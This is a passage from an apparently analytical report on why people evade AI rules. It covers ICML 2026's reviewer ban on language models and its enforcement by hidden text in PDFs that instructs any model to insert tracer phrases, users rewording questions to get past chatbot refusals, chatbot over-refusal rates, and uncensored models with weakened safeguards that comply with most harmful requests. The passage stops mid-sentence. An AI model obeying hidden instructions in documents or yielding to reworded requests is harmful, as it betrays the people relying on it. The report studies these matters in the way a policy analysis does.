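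The survey also can't distinguish evasion from innocent mistakes. Of the employees who used AI, 56% had done so at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and some may have learned only later that it wasn't. But Gillespie and colleagues think that people may have under-reported their breaches, even though the survey was anonymous. Ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because employees with AI training were more likely than others to report inappropriate or careless use (63% compared with 46%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI.

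### Workplaces that ban AI, allow it or have no rule

Breaches were most common where employers had banned generative AI, which produces text or images. The last column of the table covers uploading company or copyrighted material and other policy breaches.

| Employer's rule on generative AI, according to employees | Share of employees | AI users reporting breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
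| Policy or guidance on its use | 41% | 56% |
| No policy | 34% | 33% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans may be ineffective. The figures don't establish that, because the last column leaves out employees who obey a ban by not using AI. Most of those who remain are bound to be rule-breakers. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees under a ban use AI and 20 of them break the rules, while 75 of 100 employees elsewhere use AI and 25 of them break the rules. The breach rate among AI users is twice as high under the ban (67% compared with 33%), even though fewer employees break the rules and far fewer use AI.

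The survey contains some evidence of this hidden compliance. Among employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that their employer did not approve or allow it. Those who gave this reason make up about 4% of all employees, a sizeable group given that only 6% reported a ban.

A ban also turns acts that would be acceptable elsewhere, such as asking ChatGPT to tidy up a memo, into breaches. And some employers may have introduced a ban because staff were already misusing AI. A fair test of a ban's effect would compare how much similar employees use AI, and for what, before and after the ban.

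### Students

Students reported more breaches than employees did. Of the 2,499 students in the same survey, most of them at university, 83% regularly used AI for their studies. Among those who used it, 59% had gone against their school's or university's policies or guidance, 20% rarely and 39% at least sometimes. Three-quarters had avoided revealing their AI use.

More of the students reported breaking a rule than said their institution had one. Only 31% said it had a policy to guide the use of generative AI, and another 18% said it had a ban. Some who reported breaking a rule may have been thinking of a general rule against plagiarism or an instruction from one lecturer. Of all the students surveyed, 73% had used AI on a course without knowing whether it was allowed.

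Gillespie and colleagues relied on students' own judgement of whether they had broken a rule, without checking the rules. The sample of about 50 students per country is also too small for national comparisons. The results support the claim that many students use AI in ways they believe their institution forbids, but 59% overestimates deliberate evasion if many of them learned of the rule only afterwards.

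### A conference that let reviewers choose their rule

Peer review offers better evidence, because the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), among the largest in AI research, recorded which rule each reviewer had accepted and then tested whether they followed it. In 2026, 17,886 researchers reviewed the 24,661 papers it received.

ICML published two versions of its rules for 2026. One banned the use of language models at any stage of reviewing. The more permissive version let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reported that in a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive rule. The organisers expected some breaches under the ban, but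 hoped for fewer than at earlier conferences because most people under it would have opted in.

Reviewers stated their preference before the organisers assigned them a rule. About 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and 50% would accept either. Authors could require reviewers of their paper to follow the ban, but only if they were willing to follow it when reviewing other people's papers. According to the organisers, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule was assigned the ban. However, 486 reviewers recruited late had to accept it.

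Reviewers could hardly have missed the rule. The conference's website displayed it beside every paper they had to review, and the review form made them tick a box confirming that they had followed it and understood that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own papers. Anyone who used a language model under the ban and then ticked that box almost certainly broke the rule knowingly.

### How the organisers caught 506 reviewers

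The organisers hid text in each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, instructing any language model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand, in case a reviewer had noticed the instruction and mentioned it. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at one in 10,000.

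*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) announced the results in March. The test had flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 people who had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering them further. The rejections also penalised the reviewers' co-authors, who may have known nothing about the breach.

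The organisers caught 506 reviewers breaking the ban and rejected papers belonging to 398 of them. Some accounts of the case give 398 reviewers instead of 506 because the announcement was corrected. The original version, by Agarwal and colleagues, linked the 497 rejected papers to 506 "reciprocal reviewers", who must review other people's papers in return for having their own considered. In a correction dated 26 March, the organisers explained that the rejected papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 people weren't reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so the organisers had no paper to reject on their account.

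### How many reviewers broke the ban

The organisers caught about 4.5% of the reviewers under the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which several of the organisers co-wrote, reports that 63% of reviewers, about 11,300 people, worked under the ban. The organisers described the flagged reviews as about 1% of the total, but that total includes reviews under the permissive rule. The test flagged 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban.

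The true rate must be higher, because the test could catch only people who gave a paper to a language model and copied its output into their review. It missed people who only asked a chatbot to explain a theorem or improve a paragraph they had written, though the ban covered both. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so some copied reviews would also have escaped detection. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so careful rule-breakers could avoid it.

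Kim and colleagues used an anonymous survey in July to try to measure the violations that the organisers had missed. Of 732 respondents who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted to using a language model. The survey excluded anyone the organisers had already caught. If the respondents were typical of the other uncaught reviewers, about 26% of reviewers under the ban broke it, and the organisers caught roughly one in six of those who did. But only about 7% of all reviewers responded, and people who had broken the ban may have been more reluctant to take part.

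A third method suggests that breaches were even more common. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed only 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as written by humans, and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. However, Kim and colleagues also describe a study by Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, which tested five such programs on some 50,000 reviews and found that they often labelled a human's text as AI-written when AI had only polished it. At a big conference, even a low error rate would lead to hundreds of false accusations. Hidden instructions miss most breaches but hardly ever lead to a false accusation, so they are a better basis for punishment than detection programs, though a worse one for estimating how many people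 break the rule.

### Whether the ban changed anything

Despite these breaches, the ban reduced the use of AI. The organisers randomly assigned one of the two rules to 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. In a sample of their reviews, Pangram classed 48% of those written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% of those written under the permissive rule. Because the assignment was random, differences in the reviewers' attitudes can't easily explain the gap. This is direct evidence that a rule can change what people do even when some of them break it, at least when it forbids something convenient and fairly harmless.

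The permissive rule didn't lead to better compliance. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under it admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking a language model to suggest criticisms or draft part of the review. Most of these reviewers had presumably wanted to use AI already, so the figure doesn't show that the permissive rule caused more breaches, but it counts against the idea that people will follow a rule as long as it allows most of what they want. A partial permission is also harder to follow than a ban, because reviewers must notice when polishing a sentence turns into rewriting the argument. Several respondents said they had been unsure which uses were allowed.

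### The dispute over hidden instructions

Critics of the method object that it treats honest reviewers as suspects. The argument became public when NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, used similar hidden instructions later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, said a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on. He would rather discuss how to use AI than prohibit it.

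Auer found a hidden instruction in a NeurIPS paper and at first recommended rejection, mistakenly assuming that the paper's authors had planted it to win a favourable review, as some authors have done. Other reviewers could make the same mistake without realising it. The NeurIPS organisers said they were writing to reviewers who noticed the instructions to tell them not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer doesn't report the discovery.

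Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that does not fix the larger faults of peer review. Atito thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Kim and colleagues' survey partly supports this, since reviewers who admitted to inappropriate AI use often blamed their workload.

The ICML organisers reply that they were defending trust. The people they punished had explicitly agreed not to use language models, and Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Shah helped develop the method and gave no figures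 for this support, so his account is weak evidence of what reviewers in general think.

The reply is stronger for ICML's ban than for a rule that nobody had chosen, because some authors had let their work go to reviewers on the condition that no language model would read it, and they had no other way to check whether reviewers complied. The mistaken rejections that worry Auer are a separate problem. Better communication with reviewers could reduce them, but warning every reviewer about the hidden instructions would also make the instructions easier to avoid.

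### What consent, convenience and detection contributed

Consent may have helped somewhat. Pangram classed as human-written 59% of reviews by people who had preferred the ban, and 47% of reviews by people who had accepted either rule and been given the ban. The gap could be partly due to chance, or to the first group having less interest in using AI. Even so, agreeing to the rule was far from enough to secure compliance. Chatbot users don't get to choose their rules, so a provider has even less reason to rely on their agreement.

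Convenience seems to explain many of the breaches. Three-quarters of the reviewers who used language models, under either rule, said it had saved them time. The 506 reviewers the organisers caught had an average of 1.6 flagged reviews each, out of a typical load of nearly five. They may have used AI only for papers they did not have time or did not want to read properly, though the test could also have missed AI use in some of their other reviews. Similarly, in the Melbourne survey, employees under more strain at work were more likely to use AI carelessly or inappropriately.

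Among reviewers who explained why they had not used a language model, 62% mentioned complying with the conference's policy. Some also said that they distrusted the models' judgement or wanted to form their own, so they might not have used AI even without the policy.

It is less clear how much the threat of detection deterred anyone. Reviewers knew they could lose their own papers, a severe penalty for a researcher, but they couldn't know how likely they were to be caught. Respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey praised the hidden instructions but called them "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around them. Some wanted conferences to judge the quality of reviews and stop policing how people write them. Others thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, even if some people would always break it.

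### Why bans on dangerous content may work differently

Even if a quarter of the reviewers under ICML's ban on AI use broke it, that would be weak evidence of how many people would break a rule against using AI to make biological weapons. Almost every reviewer could save time by using AI, but very few chatbot users want to make such a weapon. Many researchers also see nothing wrong with AI help in reviewing, and hardly anyone would say the same of helping to make a weapon.

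Enforcement also differs. An AI provider can block a request, which should make rules on dangerous content harder to break, whereas ICML couldn't stop a reviewer from opening ChatGPT. But ICML could punish reviewers who used their real names and cared about their careers, which is a far stronger threat than losing a chatbot account.

AI usage policies and safety rules differ most in how much harm a breach can do. In ICML's randomised comparison, the conference accepted about 27% of papers under either rule, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviewers who broke the ban wronged authors who had asked for human reviewers, but the choice of rule made little difference to which papers got in. The conference can therefore tolerate many breaches and still gain something from its ban. A single breach of a rule against helping with biological weapons could be disastrous, even if nearly everyone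 else obeyed it.

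## Whether evasion shows that people reject a rule

All 506 reviewers whom ICML caught using language models had agreed to a rule against it. Some may have thought the ban pointless, while others may have approved of it and run out of time. People who get round chatbot refusals probably have equally mixed motives, so a provider can't infer how many people reject a rule from how many evade it. Their reasons also affect what the provider should do. Narrowing a rule makes sense if users think it is wrong, but it does little for users who support the rule and want an exception, or whose requests the rule already allowed.

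### Four reasons for the same act

Suppose a provider forbids help with opening locks. Its chatbot refuses four people, and each rewords the question until it answers. The first is an objector who thinks adults should be free to learn about lock-picking. The second is a tenant who supports the rule but has lost the key to their own flat. The third is a curious user who has no interest in locks and wants to see whether the chatbot can be made to answer. The fourth is a pupil who asked how locks work for a school project, which the policy allows but the chatbot wrongly treated as forbidden.

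All four look much the same in the provider's logs, but they should react differently to what the provider does next.

| Reason for evading | After an honest explanation | After a successful appeal | After the provider narrows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the rule is wrong (objector) | Continues, unless the reason is persuasive | Uses the permission, but evades the rule the next time it gets in the way | Stops, if the new rule allows what they want |
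| Accepts the rule but wants an exception (tenant) | Stops if the explanation says how to get one | Stops | Changes little, unless the new rule covers their case |
| Curious about the limits | Continues, and may treat the explanation as a clue | Would rarely bother to appeal | Moves on to something still forbidden |
| Met a mistaken refusal (pupil) | Clarifies the request | Stops until the next mistake | Changes little, because the old rule already allowed the request |

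Appeals are the best way to distinguish people who evade a rule they accept from people who reject it, but Anthropic counts only appeals of account bans, not of single refusals. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's offer of looser filters to security researchers and life scientists who apply for them. If researchers who used to reword their requests to get past the filters applied and then stopped evading, they had probably accepted the rule all along.

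Asking people for their reasons is less reliable, because those who don't care about a rule may claim they needed an exception, which sounds better. Many people will also have more than one reason. In the 2024 UK survey, some participants said they had wanted information, entertainment and a chance to explore the chatbot's limits.

People's reasons for evading a rule also matter for the claim that disrespect for one rule spreads to others. If the claim is right, the objector should become more willing to evade unrelated rules, such as the one against malware, and the pupil might too after enough mistaken refusals. The tenant and the curious user have no grievance against the rule, so their evasion shouldn't spread in this way.

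### Nadler's experiments on unjust laws

Legal scholars had long assumed that an unjust law makes people more willing to break other laws. In *Flouting the Law* (2005), Janice Nadler, a law professor at Northwestern University, reported that nobody seemed to have tested this. In the closest study, a tax survey, people were more likely to say they would cheat on their taxes if they had heard that the US tax authorities made a friend, neighbour or colleague pay more than they owed. But people who already planned to cheat may have been quicker to call the authorities unfair, and the survey didn't ask about other laws.

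In the first of Nadler's three experiments, 98 students read six newspaper stories, supposedly to judge the journalism. Three of the stories described laws on seizing property, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. Nadler randomly gave each student either versions that stressed the laws' benefits or versions that stressed their drawbacks. In a pilot test, other students had rated the laws 5.05 for justice in the favourable versions and 2.95 in the unfavourable ones, on a scale from 1 to 9.

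A different experimenter then presented what looked like a separate study and asked the students how likely they were, from 0% to 100%, to commit eight common offences, including speeding, copying software illegally and taking office supplies home. Students who had read about the unjust laws said they were more likely to offend. The standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 0.41, which is small to medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the "unjust" group reported a higher likelihood of offending than about two-thirds of the other group.

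None of the students guessed that the two tasks were connected, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought Nadler wanted. But they reported only what they expected to do. When Nadler tested each offence separately, only software copying showed a statistically significant difference.

In the second experiment, Nadler measured a decision rather than intentions. First, 228 students watched a television report about David Cash, a young man who saw his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino bathroom and walked away. The friend raped and murdered her. Some students then read that Cash had gone to prison for a year, and others read that he had not been punished. All the students then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping cart. He was plainly guilty, but because of his earlier convictions he would get life in prison without parole.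 The judge instructed jurors to apply the law whatever their sympathies, so Nadler counted a not-guilty verdict as disobedience.

Reading about the unjust outcome made almost no difference overall. Of the students who had read that Cash went unpunished, 43% acquitted the homeless man, compared with 41% of those who had read that Cash went to prison. Women were more likely to acquit after the unjust outcome, as Nadler had predicted, but men were less likely to. Nadler hadn't expected this difference and analyzed men and women separately only after finding no overall effect, so it may be a fluke.

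The third experiment repeated the trial online with 149 adults, and this time there was an effect, with an acquittal rate of 39% after the unjust outcome and 16% after the just one. The rate was 24% among people who had read nothing about Cash, which was not significantly different from either of the others. So the unjust outcome may have made people more disobedient, or the just one may have made them more obedient.

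These verdicts don't necessarily show a loss of respect for the law. Someone who has just read that Cash went free may find it intolerable to imprison a homeless man for life over a shopping cart. They could object to treating the two men so unequally and still respect the law in general. The first experiment is better evidence that disrespect for one law spreads to others, because a law on seizing property has no obvious connection with copying software.

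### Later tests

In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) studied small acts of dishonesty by giving students pens numbered in invisible ink and asking them to return the pens at the end of the session. The students also read an article about a doctor on trial for an illegal late-term abortion. When the article reported a conviction, 25% of students with strong moral convictions in favour of legal abortion took the pen, compared with 4% of students without such convictions. However, the published statistics imply that these were three students out of 12 and one out of 28.

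The article also described either a fair trial or one biased against the doctor, and this made no significant difference to how many pens went missing. Tyler's theory, which emphasises fair procedure, would predict a difference. Mullen and Nadler suggest that procedure matters less when people are morally certain what the outcome should be.

In the second study, adults tossed a coin in private to decide whether they could earn extra money. Of those who had just written about someone else's immoral act, 76% reported the profitable result, significantly more than the 50% expected from honest reporting. Of those who had written about an ordinary Tuesday, 60% did. One group had only about 25 people and the other 43, so chance could easily account for the difference between them.

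In *Putting Desert in Its Place* (2013), Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein reported several larger studies that used Nadler's questionnaire. They asked 530 people what they thought the maximum sentences for 17 crimes were and what they should be. In one half of the sample, people who saw a wider gap were slightly more willing to offend. The correlation was 0.22, so the gap accounted for about 5% of the variation in willingness. In the other half, the correlation was 0.1 and could have been due to chance.

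Two further experiments, with 236 and 289 people, found no significant effect. Participants who read about absurd sentences, such as 20 years for stealing a T-shirt, were no more willing to offend than those who read about reasonable ones. In one group that read about absurd sentences, the people who disagreed most with the sentences said they were less likely to offend. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein suggest that these people may have been afraid of a government capable of such punishments.

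The two researchers did reproduce Nadler's effect with her original stories, but only among law students who filled in the questionnaire immediately after reading. Those who had read about unjust laws scored 38.8 out of 100 for readiness to break the law, those who had read about Cash going free scored 37.9, and those who had read neither scored 35.2. Among other students, who filled it in seven to ten days later, the three groups didn't differ significantly. Each of these delayed groups had at most 35 students, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

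In studies from 2010, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig found a larger effect, but on a different outcome. People who read about seven real cases of extreme injustice, including an eight-year sentence for importing seafood in plastic containers instead of cardboard ones, scored about 5 on a nine-point scale of the law's moral credibility, compared with 6.2 for people who read about fairer sentences. The scale included questions about whether people would report a crime or go back to pay for petrol if they had forgotten to. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein used a version of the same scale with invented cases and found no significant difference.

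Together, these experiments suggest that reading about one injustice has a small, unreliable and short-lived effect on people's respect for other laws. They provide less evidence about repeated injustice, the main subject of Robinson and Darley's theory. A novelist whose requests a chatbot refuses every day may react more strongly than a student who reads three newspaper stories.

The type of rule also seems to matter. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein added burglary and homicide to Nadler's list of offences, and participants' willingness to obey those two laws stayed at or near 100% whatever they had read. If AI rules work the same way, irritation over a refused love scene might make people more relaxed about sharing an account, but it wouldn't make them want help with a weapon. This seriously weakens the argument that bans on erotica undermine bans on weapons. The finding is less reassuring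 about the very few people already tempted by serious crime, because a survey of a few hundred people would probably include none of them.

### Explanations and fair treatment on online platforms

J. Nathan Matias found in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (2016) that newcomers to an online forum are more likely to post comments that follow its rules when the rules are on display. Matias worked with the moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with more than 13 million subscribers. For 29 days, the forum's rules appeared at the top of some discussions but not others. The 2019 paper on the experiment, *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, reports that the assignment was random. The moderators also arranged not to know which discussions showed the rules, so that knowing couldn't affect which comments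 they removed.

The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Displaying the rules made newcomers' comments eight percentage points more likely to comply, and newcomers posted 70% more comments. Moderators had removed about 52% of newcomers' comments in the previous month. From that starting point, 52 removals out of 100 comments would become about 75 out of 170. The compliance rate can therefore improve while the total number of breaches rises, as Matias acknowledges.

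The software recorded only people who commented, so displaying the rules may have changed how newcomers behaved or attracted people more inclined to behave well. In either case, the results mostly concern newcomers who may not have known the rules. They provide little evidence about people who know a rule and think it is wrong.

General reminders about good behaviour did less in another large experiment. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven kinds of message, then a simulated social media feed. Some messages were about what other people do or approve of, and others encouraged empathy or careful thought. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. On r/science, by contrast, the rules were specific and moderators enforced them.

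Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Someone who doesn't know which rule their post broke can hardly have rejected that rule. Users who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair.

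Explaining removals is also associated with better behaviour afterwards. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* According to a later study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), they found that users who received explanations tended to post better in the same community later. The Warrington College of Business at the University of Florida describes similar findings from about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, especially when moderators had explained the reason or provided guidelines.

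Neither of these Reddit studies was randomised. Moderators may explain removals mainly to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those people might have improved anyway. A similar problem affects the finding by Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues that Twitter rule-breakers who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to reoffend. People who already respected Twitter's rules may have been more willing to see their punishment as fair.

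Fewer removals don't necessarily mean users accept the rules, either. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of 11.8 million moderation decisions on Reddit, says it is unclear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the community's norms or learned to get round them. Chatbot providers face the same uncertainty. An honest explanation helps the pupil clarify a question and the tenant find a legitimate route, but it also shows the user who objects to the rule what to avoid mentioning.

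### Evidence from chatbots

None of these studies shows that seeing a chatbot refusal as unfair makes people more willing to evade other AI rules. Nadler's participants read about laws, and the Reddit users dealt with human moderators or software that enforced a community's rules. The evidence on chatbots covers how often models refuse lawful requests and how often users push back, but it doesn't connect the two.

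The refusal rates for lawful requests, 14% in the Oversight Board's July 2026 report and about 25% in The Future of Free Speech's 2025 test, are only a rough guide to false refusals. A lawful request can still break a provider's policy, so some of these refusals may have been correct under that policy. To measure false refusals properly, researchers would have to compare each refused request with the policy that applied to it.

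The testers also chose sensitive subjects, so most users will see refusals far less often. If someone makes ten requests a day, one in 100 of them is on a sensitive subject, and the model refuses 14% of those, that person would get such a refusal about once every ten weeks. In Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's experiment, the effect of reading about an injustice was no longer detectable after ten days. If irritation with chatbots fades as quickly, most users would have gotten over one refusal long before the next. Someone who makes ten sensitive requests a day would get more than one refusal a day, so any lasting contempt for the rules is most likely among people who often write or ask about sensitive subjects.

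The UK survey comes closest to measuring how people react to refusals. Two-thirds of those who had encountered a refusal had tried to get past one, but respondents weren't asked whether they thought the refusal was unfair or whether they later evaded a different rule. Comparing people who were refused often with people who were rarely refused wouldn't show how refusals affect people, because more refusals mean more opportunities to evade, and people who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits will get more refusals.

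Conversation logs provide weak evidence that stricter models don't quickly cause contempt. In the WildChat collection, users' messages did not become more toxic after OpenAI's models became stricter in June 2023. But the site's users changed over time, and some may have become more determined to get round the rules while others gave up.

A version of Nadler's first experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers would give a random group of chatbot users several needless refusals on harmless subjects, and give the rest normal answers. The refusals would have to recur over several days, since a single bad experience is unlikely to have a lasting effect. A week or more later, in a seemingly unrelated task, the researchers would record how many people in each group tried to get past a refusal on a different subject. If disrespect spreads, more people should try in the group that got the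 needless refusals.

The same experiment could compare a bare refusal with an honest explanation and with a partial answer. For a question about locks, a partial answer might describe how the parts fit together without saying how to open one. The pupil would then have no reason to reword the question. The tenant would still be locked out and the objector would still think the rule was wrong, so both would still have a reason to try again.

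## Whether restrictions push people to uncensored models

A person whose chatbot won't write erotica can try another model. A rival hosted model may have lighter filters. An unmodified open-weight model may refuse less or cost less. An uncensored model will probably write whatever the person asks for.

People who leave a strict chatbot lose all safeguards only if they switch to an uncensored model run at home. A rival provider still has filters and bans, and an unaltered open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it. So to show that strict rules backfire, a study would have to show that the rules cause people to switch to uncensored models, not just that people leave strict chatbots.

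### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total.

The search used "roleplay" as a keyword, so it may have picked up ordinary models tuned for storytelling. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Someone who runs a model on several rented servers may download it again for each one, while a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

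The total is also small for Hugging Face. A single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all 8,608 repositories together. The repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site at the time.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a higher count of 11,598 uncensored models in July 2025. They included any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody had altered it. The most popular model on their list, with 20 million downloads, is one the French company Mistral released without any moderation. About three-quarters of the list are compressed versions of existing models, made to run on cheaper hardware. Without those, the count is roughly 3,000.

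The most recent figure, which WYSU reported in May 2026, covers only models altered by one common method. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of this growth may have little to do with demand. The method used to require expertise, but new software has made it quick and easy, so people can now publish altered models that hardly anyone wants.

| Source | Date of count | Models | What it includes |
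|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without proper safeguards, altered or not |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories whose descriptions suggest weakened safeguards |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by one common method |

### What uncensored models will answer

Sokhansanj also put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. These rates include partial answers.

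Some of the requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules. One asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, and another for a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Many people would fault a model for refusing these, so an 80% compliance rate doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

Besides writing political poems, the altered models complied with more than 75% of requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, up from almost none. This supports the concern that people who leave a provider over a minor rule also escape the major ones.

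Sokhansanj measured whether the models answered, not whether their instructions would work. Most commonly, the models in the collection had about eight billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a good home graphics card but much smaller than the leading open-weight models. For a difficult project, a person might get more help from a strong hosted model, even if it refuses some requests, than from a weak uncensored one.

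Unaltered open-weight models also vary in how often they refuse. One from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. A user who wants fewer refusals may therefore not need an uncensored model.

### Roleplay on OpenRouter

The clearest sign of users moving away from stricter models is in roleplay, where a user and a chatbot act out a story together. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that proprietary models, whose weights are not public, handled about 70% of roleplay traffic on OpenRouter in May 2025. By late 2025 their share had fallen to 42%, and open-weight models handled the rest.

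Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models appeal to these users partly because they are "often less constrained by content filters". Programming traffic fits that explanation, since filters rarely interfere with programming and proprietary models kept most of that traffic. But programmers may also care more about accuracy, where proprietary models were stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filters.

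Sexual content probably can't account for the whole shift. Only about 15% of roleplay traffic was labeled "adult", while nearly 60% fell under role-playing games. Even if all the adult traffic had moved from proprietary to open-weight models, it would explain about 15 points of the 28-point fall. The 15% figure could be too low, because the labeling program read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, and a story can turn sexual later. Filters may also interfere with violent games.

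Price is another possible cause. People who talk to a fictional character for hours use a lot of tokens, and a popular DeepSeek model cost 39 cents per million tokens, a fifth of the price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a proprietary model, cost only 15 cents. Across all tasks on the service, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, though Aubakirova and colleagues say hobbyists are much more sensitive to price than businesses are.

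Open-weight models also improved. Developers trained them on dialogue and worked on keeping characters consistent, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and use of open-weight models in general jumped after major releases. Some people may have switched simply because these models wrote better stories.

The sample adds further uncertainty. OpenRouter categorized only about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Those customers probably care more about price than others do, and people with embarrassing requests may have declined. Many customers are also developers who run apps for other people, so if one popular roleplay app changed its model, OpenRouter's figures could shift considerably even if none of the app's users had chosen to switch. Because the figures are shares, proprietary models may have lost share while their roleplay traffic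 grew.

Three of the study's five authors work for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OpenRouter earns money from customers who use many companies' models, so it has an interest in showing that users move freely between them. Outsiders can't check the private data behind the figures, though OpenRouter's interest is no reason to dismiss them. Aubakirova and colleagues also didn't test the explanation about filters, so it remains an interpretation.

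Whatever caused the shift, few of these users seem to have moved to uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter on 3 October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. That model could have attracted more than its share of traffic, but most of the roleplay probably went to ordinary open-weight models on companies' servers, where somebody could still enforce a usage policy. OpenRouter's data don't cover people who run models at home, so the study can't show how many users left hosted models altogether.

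### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Sudden bans offer better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can compare people who lost access with similar people who didn't. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban.

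On the first working day of the ban, Italians' search interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, was 52 points above the estimate on Google's 0-to-100 scale. The average difference over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor, an anonymity network, hardly changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by almost 10% through unlisted ones, which are harder to block.

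Kreitmeir and Raschky call this "tentative evidence" that Italians got round the ban. They had no daily data on how many people used a VPN. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, also found that VPN searches rose and then returned to normal after the ban ended, but it had no data on individual users either.

People who looked for a VPN were presumably trying to evade the ban and keep using ChatGPT, not switch to another model. The ban didn't apply to rivals such as Claude, but Kreitmeir and Raschky didn't measure whether people moved to them or to open-weight models. The results might also be different now that open-weight models are far more capable than in 2023. And the ban took away the whole product, while a rule against erotica leaves users free to do everything else with ChatGPT, which gives them less reason to leave.

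Estimates of how much the ban disrupted people's work vary widely. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days. They thought this was because the programmers were busy finding ways round the ban. The 2024 version covered more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000, and found no significant change in output overall and an increase among less experienced programmers. *Beyond Code* reports an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity. Studies have found a rise in VPN searches more consistently than any effect on work.

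### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws on pornography show more fully what people do when a website blocks them. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult sites to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub and some other large sites responded by blocking everyone in those states, while others ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* used data on individuals' browsing to measure how people responded.

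Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. The other 50 hours, on sites that did, divided roughly as follows:

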